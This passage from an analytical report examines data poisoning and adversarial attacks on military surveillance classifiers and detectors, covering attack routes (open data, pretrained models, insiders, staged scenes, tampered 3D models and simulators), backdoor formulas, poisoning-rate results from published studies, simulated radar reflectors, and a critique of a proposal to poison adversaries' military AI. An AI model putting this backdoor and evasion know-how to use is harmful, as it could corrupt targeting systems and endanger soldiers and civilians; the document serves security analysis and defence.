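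Radar developers are less exposed to this trick than optical developers, because radar sets like MSTAR are fixed files rather than lists of web addresses. The West Point team, for example, trained its optical tank detector partly on clips from YouTube, where anyone can upload a video. The National Academies report warns that tampering with open data can compromise a system even when developers add their own mission data. It also points out that an adversary who can only read the training and test sets can use them to look for ways to make the system fail.

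### Pretrained models

Developers often download a network that someone else has trained on general images and then adjust it with their own. A backdoor in the original network may survive the adjustment. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) describes backdoored networks that were adjusted to locate cars in street scenes. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker intended, was 10 to 12 per cent. The backdoor was weak, but it survived a change of both task and dataset.

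Attackers already use model-sharing sites to spread malware, a simpler attack than teaching a classifier to misidentify something. Smith and Ingram (2025), two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, report in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face in early 2024. These files exploited a flaw that lets a model file run an attacker's code when someone loads it. More appeared in 2025.

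### Labelling contractors and insiders

An annotator working for a labelling contractor could deliberately mislabel a few chosen images among thousands of correct ones. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 study in which researchers planted a trigger by changing labels, without altering the images.

Hershkovitz cites research that found 25 to 35 per cent of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable. Hershkovitz infers that a coordinated 3 to 5 per cent of annotators could significantly alter a model. But the research mostly measured careless or insincere answers from online workers, and the 3 to 5 per cent figure is an extrapolation, so neither is strong evidence about vetted staff at a defence contractor.

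An engineer inside the organisation could change the data after everyone else has checked it. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer who wants the United States to poison its adversaries' data, thinks a compromised engineer would offer the best chance of success but would also be the most difficult and risky option (*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, Lieber Institute, 2025). Hershkovitz adds that AI agents with standing access to internal data could become a new kind of insider. An attacker who took control of one could alter the data it collects without recruiting anybody.

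### Shared combat-data platforms

Ukraine's platforms give many developers access to the same data. Up to 12 British defence companies may train models on Avengers Labs, and the data will stay inside Ukraine's protected system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). Ukraine also plans to merge Avengers Labs with Brave1 Dataroom, partly to improve models that detect and intercept Shahed drones, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (Компьютерное Обозрение).

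A locked platform makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with the data. But if a poisoned batch gets in, every partner that trains on it may pick up the same error. If an army compared two companies' classifiers as a check, the two could agree because both had learned from the same poisoned frames.

Testing on the same platform could also hide poisoned data. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Ukrainian companies both train and validate their algorithms on the Dataroom, which involves the American software company Palantir. If someone had mislabelled a type of vehicle throughout the collection, a classifier that repeated the mistake would score well. These are inferences from how the platforms work, and nobody has reported poisoned data on any of them.

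### Scenes staged for the camera

An enemy can also poison a training set without hacking, by controlling what the cameras record. The National Academies report lists camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to corrupt training data and labels even when cyber defences hold. It recommends exercises in which a mock adversary has to influence training using only these methods.

Suppose an army fixes the same bright panel to the roofs of its lorries for a year, where foreign satellites can see them. The other side's annotators correctly label the vehicles as lorries, and the classifier learns that the panel indicates a lorry. On the day of an attack, the army puts the panels on its tanks so that the classifier will mistake them for lorries. This would be a clean-label backdoor in which the victim collected and labelled all the images.

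The hypothetical plan has weaknesses. The panel would have to be visible at the satellite's resolution and rare on other vehicles. The army could not know which images its opponent had used for training, and it could find out whether the classifier had learned the association only by sending its tanks forward.

Frequent retraining makes staging more attractive to an adversary because it shortens the delay between the display and its effect. With overnight retraining, as in Project Maven, that delay could be very short. According to the National Academies report, retraining on operational data keeps a model up to date, but some of that data shows whatever the adversary chose to display.

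### What changes when the images are synthetic

A developer who simulates images in-house no longer depends on public photographs or hired annotators, and an enemy cannot stage a scene inside the simulator. But the developer now depends on the files the simulator uses, and a fault in one of them can affect much more of the training data than a bad photograph or label would.

| | Measured images | Simulated radar images | Images from a downloaded generator |
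|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the labels | Annotators | The software | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Can an enemy stage the scene? | Yes | No | Only in the pictures the generator learned from |
| Outside files the developer relies on | Images and label files | 3D models, sometimes the simulator | The generator |
| Reach of one altered file | Often a single image | Every image of a class | Every image of a class, or more |

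In the French radar studies, Camus and colleagues used one downloaded 3D model per class in their August 2026 work, as in their 2022 study and their comparison of two simulators. Each model in the 2026 work produced 2,160 of the 21,600 base images, or 64,800 images with the 30 ground variants. Someone who altered a single model before the team downloaded it would therefore have altered every training image of that class, a tenth of the whole set. An attacker would have to change thousands of separate images to do the same to a measured dataset. This is an inference from the published method, and nobody has reported such an attack on these studies or any others.

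A false corner on the model of a tank, like the accidental one on the team's old BTR-60, might make the classifier miss real tanks. An attacker could instead add the corner to the model of a lorry. If the classifier learned to treat the resulting bright point as a sign of a lorry, the enemy could bolt a cheap metal reflector to a tank, and the classifier would mistake the tank for a lorry.

This might not work reliably. The attacker would have to guess which of many available models a developer would choose. In their earlier studies, Camus and colleagues simplified some meshes by hand, which gave them a chance to notice anything odd. They also erased half of each vehicle's brightest points at random during training, which should make a network less dependent on any one of them. A classifier that relied on a reflector to recognise lorries might also do badly in tests on real lorries, which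 are easy to photograph. However, the team found the accidental errors in its models only by comparing them with photographs of the exact vehicles in MSTAR, and there may be few photographs of a new enemy vehicle.

No one seems to have published a test of a tampered vehicle model in a radar simulator. The closest experiments involve image generators, robot simulators, and downloadable 3D scenes.

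In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned an image generator by adding a pattern to the pictures of one class and training a diffusion model on the altered data. When a user asked for that class by its ordinary name, the model produced correct-looking pictures that contained the pattern. The user then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. The classifier put 99.6 per cent of test pictures bearing the most effective pattern into the attacker's class, and 63 per cent of those bearing the least effective. Its accuracy on normal pictures was 94 per cent, about the same as without any generated pictures, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

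Those pictures were thumbnails of everyday objects, and the team had trained the generator from scratch. Corrupting an existing generator was harder. Simply training Stable Diffusion further on poisoned pictures produced an attack success rate of only 2.5 per cent. The rate rose to 46.5 per cent after the team adapted both the pattern and the training method, and a simpler pattern reached 63.7 per cent. This extra training takes about an hour.

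A military developer with few real photographs might be especially vulnerable. In one of the team's tests, each class had 5 real pictures and 800 generated ones, and the backdoor still worked. However, the users in these experiments used the generator without modifying it. The Dutch team that generated images of military vehicles first adapted the FLUX model to each vehicle type using photographs. This adaptation might weaken a hidden pattern or leave it intact.

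*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attack, called Daze, that a dishonest simulator developer could use. The developer makes small changes to how the simulated world behaves, which plant a backdoor in a program that learns there by trial and error. The developer does not need to see or alter the program's rewards. The experiments included a small wheeled robot but no image classifiers, so they support the general idea of planting a backdoor through a simulator but do not show that it would work for target recognition.

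Tampering with 3D scenes is a closer match to aerial surveillance. In *ComplicitSplat*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) edited a 3D scene so that a car looked normal from the ground but like bare road from above. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, a format that builds scenes from many coloured blobs, each of which can change colour with the viewing direction. Detectors that could find the car from the side missed it from overhead.

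This attack fooled detectors that had already been trained, so it is not poisoning. But if a developer rendered overhead training images from the edited scene, the software would draw a box around a patch of road and label it "car". *GaussTrap* (2025) suggests how such a scene might reach a developer. Large scenes are expensive to build, so people with small budgets download them from open repositories, where an attacker can upload a doctored copy.

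Making images in-house is therefore safest for developers who also build their own 3D models and control their own simulator. Developers who download these parts rely on fewer suppliers, but each supplier can affect many more images.

### How serious the threat is

Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and argues that an attacker does not have to break into a classified system, because it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems will collect it. Defending is harder than attacking, since screening misses poison designed to look normal, audits of finished models are expensive, and methods for removing a backdoor are immature. Hershkovitz predicts that poisoned ISR systems will miss enemy forces and lead to attacks on friendly ones. Satellites are a particular concern in the report because their users often have no independent way to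 check what is on the ground, so a poisoned classifier could run for months before anyone noticed.

The report's strongest evidence comes from outside the military. Its four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to post racist messages in 2016; the 2023 work on web datasets; a pro-Kremlin network that placed more than 1,900 links in Wikipedia; and an experiment on software that predicts drug doses. Two of these were research demonstrations, and none involved a surveillance classifier. The report also illustrates hidden poisoning with a study in which stickers on a stop sign fooled a vision model, but that model had been trained normally, so the study is an example of evasion rather than poisoning.

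Other specialists expect attackers to rely on ordinary hacking. The National Academies report considers cyber access the most likely route to an AI system, and says that traditional threats such as software flaws and insiders often outweigh the newer ones. It adds that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems. Smith and Ingram similarly argue that, for an attacker who already has cyber access, attacking the surrounding software is often more practical than using mathematical attacks on the model.

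These views conflict with Hershkovitz's less than they seem to. The National Academies' doubts about practicality concern access to the model, whereas a poisoner needs access only to some of the data, and hacking is one way to get it. The disagreement is mainly about what an intruder would do next. Someone inside a network could steal the images, shut the system down or replace the finished model, all with quicker and more certain results than poisoning. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who expects to lose access and wants the damage to last, or who never had access and can only influence what the victim collects.

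### The case for using it as a weapon

Conti proposes that the United States exploit the same weakness by secretly corrupting the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime, so that their drones, for instance, misidentify American vehicles.

The legal argument rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the American role. Such action requires a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition, and that Pentagon rules already allow intelligence units to exploit foreign military technology with the proper authority. The military could support an operation led by another agency, as it did in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

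Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind poisoning operations in peacetime but would apply three of its principles anyway. Distinction would limit targets to military systems, such as a model that recognises military vehicles. Proportionality would require triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage, though Conti concedes that poisoning can make errors more likely but cannot guarantee them.

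Conti's case for poisoning is weakest on the risk to civilians. Conti warns that a misfire caused by poisoning could destroy the wrong thing, and says planners should prevent this. But Conti also counts misfires as a benefit, because they would make the enemy less effective, and expects some enemies to keep using damaged systems. The errors would then harm people near the intended target. A narrow backdoor that hides American tanks is less dangerous to civilians than a general loss of accuracy, but the attacker would have little chance to test how the finished model behaves. Conti also says that an enemy whose AI killed civilians might blame the United States, particularly if it found traces of interference.

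Retaliation is the other main risk. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military and related industries use open, commercial and foreign data. Rivals could corrupt terrain data or cause American systems to misidentify friendly forces. Conti concludes that the country needs to be able to poison data and to defend against poisoning, and says that adversaries are already developing such attacks, but gives no example. One could equally conclude that the country with the most exposed data has the most to lose if data poisoning becomes normal.

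Conti's evidence that agents could get close to foreign training data is also weak. According to a figure the article cites, over 90 per cent of Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States stay there afterwards, so most of them are not working in Chinese military laboratories.

Hershkovitz repeatedly cites Conti's article in the chapter on military systems to support the claim that poisoning threatens those systems. But the article describes only hypothetical attacks, so the citations add no independent evidence for the claim.

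### Known incidents

None of these works reports a confirmed case of poisoning in a fielded ISR model. In *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, published in Breaking Defense in July 2026, the analyst Mark Ginsberg wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had encountered the problem in its own systems. Ginsberg's examples concern language models and include Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use for training, and a finding that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model.

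The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no poisoning has occurred. A government that discovered poisoning would probably keep it secret, and the attacker would have no reason to announce it. The victim might also mistake poisoning for an ordinary failure. Snow and unfamiliar targets are enough to explain Project Maven's failures in Ukraine in 2022, so an analyst who saw a poisoned classifier fail in similar conditions would have good reason to blame the weather.

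## How poisoned training data causes targets to be misidentified

The errors a poisoned model makes depend on whether the attacker changed the labels, the images or both. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that most backdoor attacks change both.

The basic grid has 21,600 simulated radar images, 2,160 for each of ten vehicles. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, an attacker would alter 216 of them.

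### Flipped labels

Suppose someone with access to the label file changes the label on 216 T-72 images to "ZIL-131", the lorry. A tenth of the T-72 images now have the wrong label. If those images are scattered at random, nothing in them tells the network which labels are wrong. Treating the choice as one between two classes, the average training loss on T-72 images is

loss(p) = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

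where p is the network's confidence that the vehicle is a T-72. The loss is smallest at p = 0.9, so the classifier becomes less confident but still gives the right answer. Its answer changes only when more than half of the images that look alike have the wrong label. For a whole class, that takes at least 1,081 images, or 5 per cent of the set.

Wrong labels do more damage when they are concentrated in a narrow range of viewing angles. The grid has 216 images of each vehicle within any 36-degree sector of azimuth. If all the wrong labels fell in one sector, the classifier would probably mistake the T-72 for a lorry whenever the radar viewed it from that side.

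In both cases the errors occur on ordinary images, so a test with correctly labelled images of T-72s from every direction would reveal them. Zhao and colleagues point out that a large network can memorise odd examples without getting normal ones wrong, so random label flips may affect it even less.

### Altered images with correct labels

An attacker who cannot change the labels can add a false clue to the images. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight target classes from the MSTAR radar dataset, with each image reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Their classifier was a tensor network, a method from quantum physics that can be used in place of a neural network. In one test, they changed one background pixel in every image so that its brightness indicated the class. In another, they multiplied the background by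 a faint speckle pattern that was different for each class.

| Change to every training image | Accuracy on images with the same change | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.05% |
| One background pixel | 99.30% | 92.68% |
| Background speckle pattern | 99.86% | 82.18% |

A developer who tested on images from the same poisoned collection would have seen a slight improvement. The loss of up to 17 points appears only on clean images. The experiment altered every image, so it does not show what altering 1 per cent of them would do, but it gives a rough idea of the harm a tampered 3D model could cause.

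An attacker can also make a network misidentify one particular object by altering training images that are correctly labelled. During training, each image shifts the network's settings in some direction. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, made faint changes to correctly labelled images so that together they shifted the settings in a similar direction to mislabelled images of a chosen car. The trained network then misclassifies that car without any trigger on it.

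The team altered 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday things, and gave the simulated attacker ten photographs of a real car from different angles. On about 90 other views of the car, a ResNet-18 network gave the attacker's chosen label 90.13 per cent of the time, compared with 1.11 per cent without poisoning. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.15 to 91.99 per cent.

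An attacker cannot choose the angle from which a drone will see a vehicle, so it matters that an attack works from different viewpoints. An earlier method that used a single photograph of the car worked mainly near the angle of that photograph. Chen and colleagues also targeted a species of bird instead of an individual object, which is closer to targeting a type of vehicle. With 20 photographs of the species, their attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time.

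These results depend on what the attacker knows. The simulated attacker had the training set and, for the 90 per cent result, also knew the network's design. When the team prepared the images using a different network, the attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time on average. Compressing the training images as JPEGs cut the success rate to 0.07 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on clean images to 83.6 per cent. The test photographs showed real cars, but the poison existed only in image files.

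### How a backdoor works

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually adds a trigger to some training images and gives them the label of the class that the model should report. The standard formula for the altered image is

x′ = x(1 − m) + t·m,

where x is the original image, t is the trigger and m is a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the trigger replaces it. Values in between blend the two. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 100 under a trigger pixel of 200 becomes 180 if m is 0.8. For a small patch, m is 0 everywhere outside the patch.

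If D is the whole training set and D_bd the altered part, the poisoning rate is

ρ = |D_bd| / |D|,

and training minimises the total loss on both parts:

Σ_clean loss(f(x), y) + Σ_altered loss(f(x′), y_target).

Suppose the attacker adds a small pattern to 216 of the T-72 images and labels them "ZIL-131", a lorry. The other 21,384 images have correct labels and no pattern. If the network ignores the pattern, its answers don't match the labels on the 216 altered images, a training error of 1 per cent. It can reduce that error to zero by reporting a ZIL-131 when the pattern is present and judging by the vehicle otherwise, so training favours this backdoor.

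Assigning the same number of wrong labels at random, without the trigger pattern, only lowered the network's confidence. The trigger makes the difference because it distinguishes the mislabelled images from the rest. Only 10 per cent of all T-72 images are labelled as lorries, but all of those with the pattern are.

This also explains why accuracy on clean images stays high. The network can classify images without the trigger using the same features as an unpoisoned network would. If the trigger appears by chance on a share τ of ordinary test images, relying on it can lower test accuracy by at most τ, which is zero for a pattern that never appears by accident. The attack also removes 216 correctly labelled T-72 images from the set, but the remaining 1,944 cover nearly the same views.

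Researchers therefore report both accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate on images with the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the first.

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, showed that poisoning a small number of training images can be enough to create a backdoor. Their trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and they trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

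| Poisoning rate | Altered images | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 93.92% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.54% | 94.00% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 72.31% | 94.14% |
| 0.4% | 200 | 85.05% | 94.20% |
| 1% | 500 | 99.44% | 94.38% |

Raising the number of altered images from 50 to 100 took the backdoor from almost useless to working most of the time. The threshold was different for other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the backdoor succeeded 61 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it succeeded 0.17 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent and 88 per cent of the time at a rate of 1 per cent. These early results on everyday pictures show that very low poisoning rates can work, but they do not establish a threshold for military images.

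### Backdoors in radar and overhead images

Radar classifiers are also vulnerable, at least when the attacker can edit the image files. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, used random noise in some of an image's pixels as a trigger, and used a search program to balance the attack's success rate against how visible the change was. They tested the attack on MSTAR and on FUSAR-Ship, a set of radar images of ships. The attack outperformed five existing backdoors on both criteria across six kinds of network.

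Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, studied backdoors in federated learning. In this method, several organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates to its settings instead of images. This might appeal to allies who want a common classifier but will not share their radar archives. With one malicious participant out of ten and no defence, the attack succeeded 85.2 per cent of the time on MSTAR. The shared model still identified 92.8 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 95.0 per cent without an attack.

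In a related test, malicious participants poisoned 10 per cent of their own images. The attack succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 91.2 per cent. When they poisoned 30 per cent, the success rate rose to 97.3 per cent, but accuracy on clean images fell to 85.3 per cent. The malicious participants also controlled their own part of the training, which gave them more power than an attacker who can only add poisoned images to a dataset. Hou and colleagues add that speckle, the grain found in all radar images, helps to hide a trigger.

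The 2022 survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* describes backdoors in models trained on aerial land-use scenes from the UC Merced dataset. It also describes an attack that uses a trigger too faint for people to see against a model that labels the land cover in each pixel of overhead images from the Zurich Summer dataset.

All these radar and overhead experiments altered image files rather than putting a trigger on the ground and recording it with a sensor. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on trained radar classifiers, reports that nobody had physically demonstrated any attack on a radar recognition system. Researchers call attacks with simulated reflectors "physical".

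A radar trigger designed in an image file is hard to reproduce in the field. The backdoor formula blends pixel brightness, whereas a real reflector's echo reinforces or cancels the echoes from the vehicle and the ground. Two overlapping echoes with strengths of 3 and 4 can combine to give a strength anywhere from 1 to 7 as the vehicle turns, so a pattern that works reliably in a file may not stay stable on a real tank. A strong reflector well away from other bright points would be less affected.

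### Why detectors may be harder to poison

A classifier gives one label per image, so a backdoor only has to change that label. A detector also locates each object, so an attacker might want it to mislabel an object, put the box in the wrong place, report objects that don't exist or miss real ones. Detectors typically evaluate many overlapping boxes for each object, so hiding a vehicle means suppressing all of them.

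The position and size of the trigger also matter more in drone images than in images for a classifier, which usually show one object in the centre. A marked vehicle can appear anywhere in a drone's picture and at almost any size, and different parts of the network process it each time. The network may learn to respond to the trigger in one corner but not elsewhere.

Object detectors are vulnerable to backdoors, but attackers cannot simply reuse the ones that work on classifiers. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), physical backdoors designed for classifiers had practically no effect on object detectors, while an attack designed for detectors succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time for most classes. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes another attack designed for detectors, which made objects escape detection in both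 edited images and physical scenes.

### TNO's test on military vehicles

The most direct evidence on military targets comes from *AutoDetect*, a TNO paper by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025). The team built a dataset, MilCivVeh, by collecting 1,456 pictures from public sources and labelling 2,438 objects in them as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. The paper introduces a tool for finding poisoned images, but the team first measured how well an attack worked.

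The team used a modified version of the attack in *BadDet* (2022), which adds a patch to an image and changes the labels of the objects in it. An opponent could in principle print such a patch and fix it to a tank or a building. The team put a colourful patch in the top-left corner of some training images, blended so that it supplied 80 per cent of the brightness there, and labelled every object in those images "military truck". They then trained the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 and tested them on images with and without the patch.

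The table shows the range of results for nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The F1 score has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of a detector's reports that are correct with the share of objects it finds.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
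| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The attack was weak and conspicuous. Even with 40 per cent of the images poisoned, it succeeded at most about half the time, and the score on clean images fell by 18 to 32 points. The original attack did better on everyday photographs. With 30 per cent of the images poisoned, it succeeded against YOLOv3 48.5 per cent of the time on one standard dataset and 75.7 per cent on another.

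The patch may have contributed little. Its size had no consistent effect, and the detectors often mistook unpatched vehicles for trucks at least as frequently as patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels probably caused the errors, and the arithmetic supports this. At a 40 per cent poisoning rate, a detector that ignores the patch is trained on data in which about four in ten cars and tanks have the wrong label, close to the one-half at which its answer would change.

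The success rates in the table therefore overstate how well the backdoor works. Isolating the patch's effect requires subtracting the rate at which the same detector mistakes unpatched vehicles for trucks, and the result would often be close to zero.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that this attack requires altering a substantial portion of the data, so it may not be practical. A person checking the images could notice that a fifth of them had wrong labels, and a test on correctly labelled images would also expose the problem. The team still considers success rates of 17 per cent or more a possible danger in operations.

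MilCivVeh has only 1,456 images, mostly of large vehicles seen from ground level, and the patches existed only in the image files. The dataset's small size could make the attack look harder than it is, because the detectors may have had too few patched examples to learn from. Twenty per cent of the dataset is only 291 images, and the training portion contained fewer.

### DETOUR

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) obtained a much stronger backdoor at similar poisoning rates. They used DETR, a detector that compares all parts of an image with one another, and trained it on COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs and 80 classes of object. The trigger was an ordinary mug, which they photographed from several sides and pasted into the training images at different positions and sizes.

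The researchers testing DETOUR altered 30 per cent of the training images to make the detector misname objects, and 70 per cent to make objects disappear. The table compares DETOUR with an older attack whose patch always sits in the same corner during training. The scores in the last column only require boxes to fit objects loosely.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Success with trigger in the corner | Average success over all positions | mAP on clean images |
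|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | – | 72.2 |
| Objects become "person", fixed patch | 30% | 85.2% | 4.5% | 70.5 |
| Objects become "person", DETOUR | 30% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 70.2 |
| Objects disappear, fixed patch | 70% | 96.7% | 16.2% | 71.3 |
| Objects disappear, DETOUR | 70% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 71.1 |

The two attacks work about equally well in the corner. Elsewhere the fixed patch usually fails, and an enemy tank will rarely appear in that corner of a drone's picture. Size caused a similar problem in a preliminary test. The patch was always 50 pixels wide in training, and when the team shrank it to 10 pixels, the success rate fell from 87 per cent to below 10 per cent. The patch would also shrink in the picture if the drone climbed.

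DETOUR shows that heavy poisoning can leave a detector's ordinary performance largely intact. With 30 per cent of the training images poisoned, the score on clean images fell by about 2 points, while TNO's detectors lost between 8 and 17. The contrast is large, although the two studies use different scores. One likely reason is the amount of data, since 30 per cent of COCO is about 35,400 images. Another is that DETR can more easily connect a patch in one part of an image with an object in another.

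The study is weaker evidence against TNO's doubts about practicality. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and then offers the finished model for download. An army that adopted such a model would be vulnerable, but an attacker who could only insert images into the army's own dataset would have much less power. The team also used photographs of a real mug, but pasted them into image files for both training and testing.

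### How much data an attacker must alter

Other studies of detectors have produced mixed results. *BadDet+* (2026) tested existing attacks on traffic signs, and its results support TNO's. When the attacker could only poison the data, the original BadDet method for making detectors misidentify objects worked on two of the detectors, and only at poisoning rates above 50 per cent.

*CIS-BA* (2025) found that a detector backdoor does not always require poisoning tens of per cent of the training data. Its trigger was a relationship between objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. In video tests with YOLOv3, the attack's success rate rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off once about 0.9 per cent of the training images contained the trigger. Detection of ordinary objects remained stable.

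| Study | Model under attack | Share altered | Attack success rate | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and Ghanem | Everyday-image classifier | 1% | 99.4% | Image files |
| Chen and colleagues | Everyday-image classifier | 1% | 90.1% | Poison in files, photographs of a real car |
| Hou and colleagues | Shared radar classifier | 10% of malicious participants' images | 88.5% | Image files |
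| Liezenga and colleagues | Military vehicle detector | 20–40% | 5–52% | Image files |
| Liu and colleagues | Everyday-object detector | 30% (misnaming) | 84.7% | Photographed mug pasted into files |
| *CIS-BA* | Everyday-object detector | 0.9% | Levels off | Video |

The disagreement comes partly from how poisoning is measured. *BadDet+* notes that "poisoning rate" means different things in different methods. Even when everyone counts images, a percentage can mislead, because what the model learns may depend on the number of altered examples rather than their share of the dataset. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which would be more than 20 per cent of MilCivVeh.

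The success of a poisoning attack evidently depends on the task, the type of trigger and the attacker's control over training, as well as the number of poisoned images. Hou and colleagues had only 2,814 radar training images to divide among ten participants. One malicious participant would hold about 281 of them on average, so even poisoning half would alter only about 140 images. That was enough to create a strong backdoor in a classifier, while TNO's attack on detectors achieved little with a comparable number.

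For a classifier trained on 21,600 images, altering 216 of them (1 per cent) could well be enough to cause misidentification. For a detector, the same number might be more than enough with a trigger like the one in *CIS-BA*, but far too few with TNO's patch. A defender therefore cannot rely on TNO's 20 per cent as the minimum an attacker would need.

Attackers can also poison a large share of the training data more easily when it is simulated. One tampered 3D model could affect 10 per cent of the radar grid, and a reviewer looking for wrong labels would find none.

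## Deceptive inputs and false terrain

An enemy without access to the training data can still deceive the finished model by changing what its sensor records. In the best-known example of such evasion, which Hershkovitz uses to illustrate poisoning, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a normally trained classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign.

### From camouflage to computed patterns

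Camouflage and decoys require no knowledge of the model. Camouflage makes a detector miss real vehicles, and decoys make it report vehicles that are not there. Enough false reports could keep every analyst busy, or lead an army to ignore its own software. In Stein and colleagues' experiment, ordinary camouflage lowered a detector's score by about 30 points, although it was not designed to fool software.

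A computed attack is tailored to a model. The attacker looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes the model f give the wrong label:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The limit ε keeps the change δ faint. To find δ, the attacker usually follows the gradient of the model's error, as developers do in adversarial training. The attacker needs a model to compute this gradient, but not necessarily the victim's, because a change computed for one model often fools another.

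In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the US think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's knowledge. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday pictures. The network's accuracy was 73 per cent before they altered every pixel of the test images.

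| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy helped the defender surprisingly little. The RAND team suggests this may be because CIFAR-10's images are so alike that the attacker's own model turned out much like the victim's. Military images from different sensors would probably differ more.

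An enemy can't edit the pixels in someone else's camera, but it can print a pattern and fix it to a vehicle. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed such patches by minimising

loss = highest detection score + 0.01 × unprintable colour + 2.5 × roughness.

The first term favours patches that hide the car from the detector. The second penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur. The software also randomly resized, rotated and brightened the image during the calculation so that the patch would work from more than one viewpoint.

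### Simulated radar reflectors

Ordinary paint does little to a radar image, so an enemy who wants to deceive the radar usually has to send extra energy back to it with a reflector or a transmitter. A corner reflector is three metal plates at right angles, which return a pulse towards its source. According to the RAND study, one 30 centimetres wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure nearby objects.

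Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, calculated where such objects would do most harm. They described each simulated reflector with seven numbers for its strength, position, length, orientation and the way its echo varies with frequency and angle. Their software then adjusted these numbers, Θ, to

maximise loss(f(x + I(Θ)), y),

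where I(Θ) is the radar image of the reflectors alone. The team attacked eight networks that identified 96 to 98 per cent of MSTAR test images correctly. It used 1,000 images that all eight had classified correctly, so every error was due to the attack. The table shows how often the reflectors fooled the networks.

| Simulated reflectors | Least vulnerable network | Average of eight | Most vulnerable network |
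|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 77.1% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 87.2% | 93.0% |

In these tests the attacker had access to the target network. When the team computed three reflectors on one network and used them against another, the attack succeeded 25.7 per cent of the time on average, or 33.0 per cent when the first network was VGG11. Three reflectors computed on the target network itself succeeded 87.2 per cent of the time, so an attacker without the target network lost well over half of the effect. Even that attacker had the advantage of a stand-in network trained on the same MSTAR images as the target.

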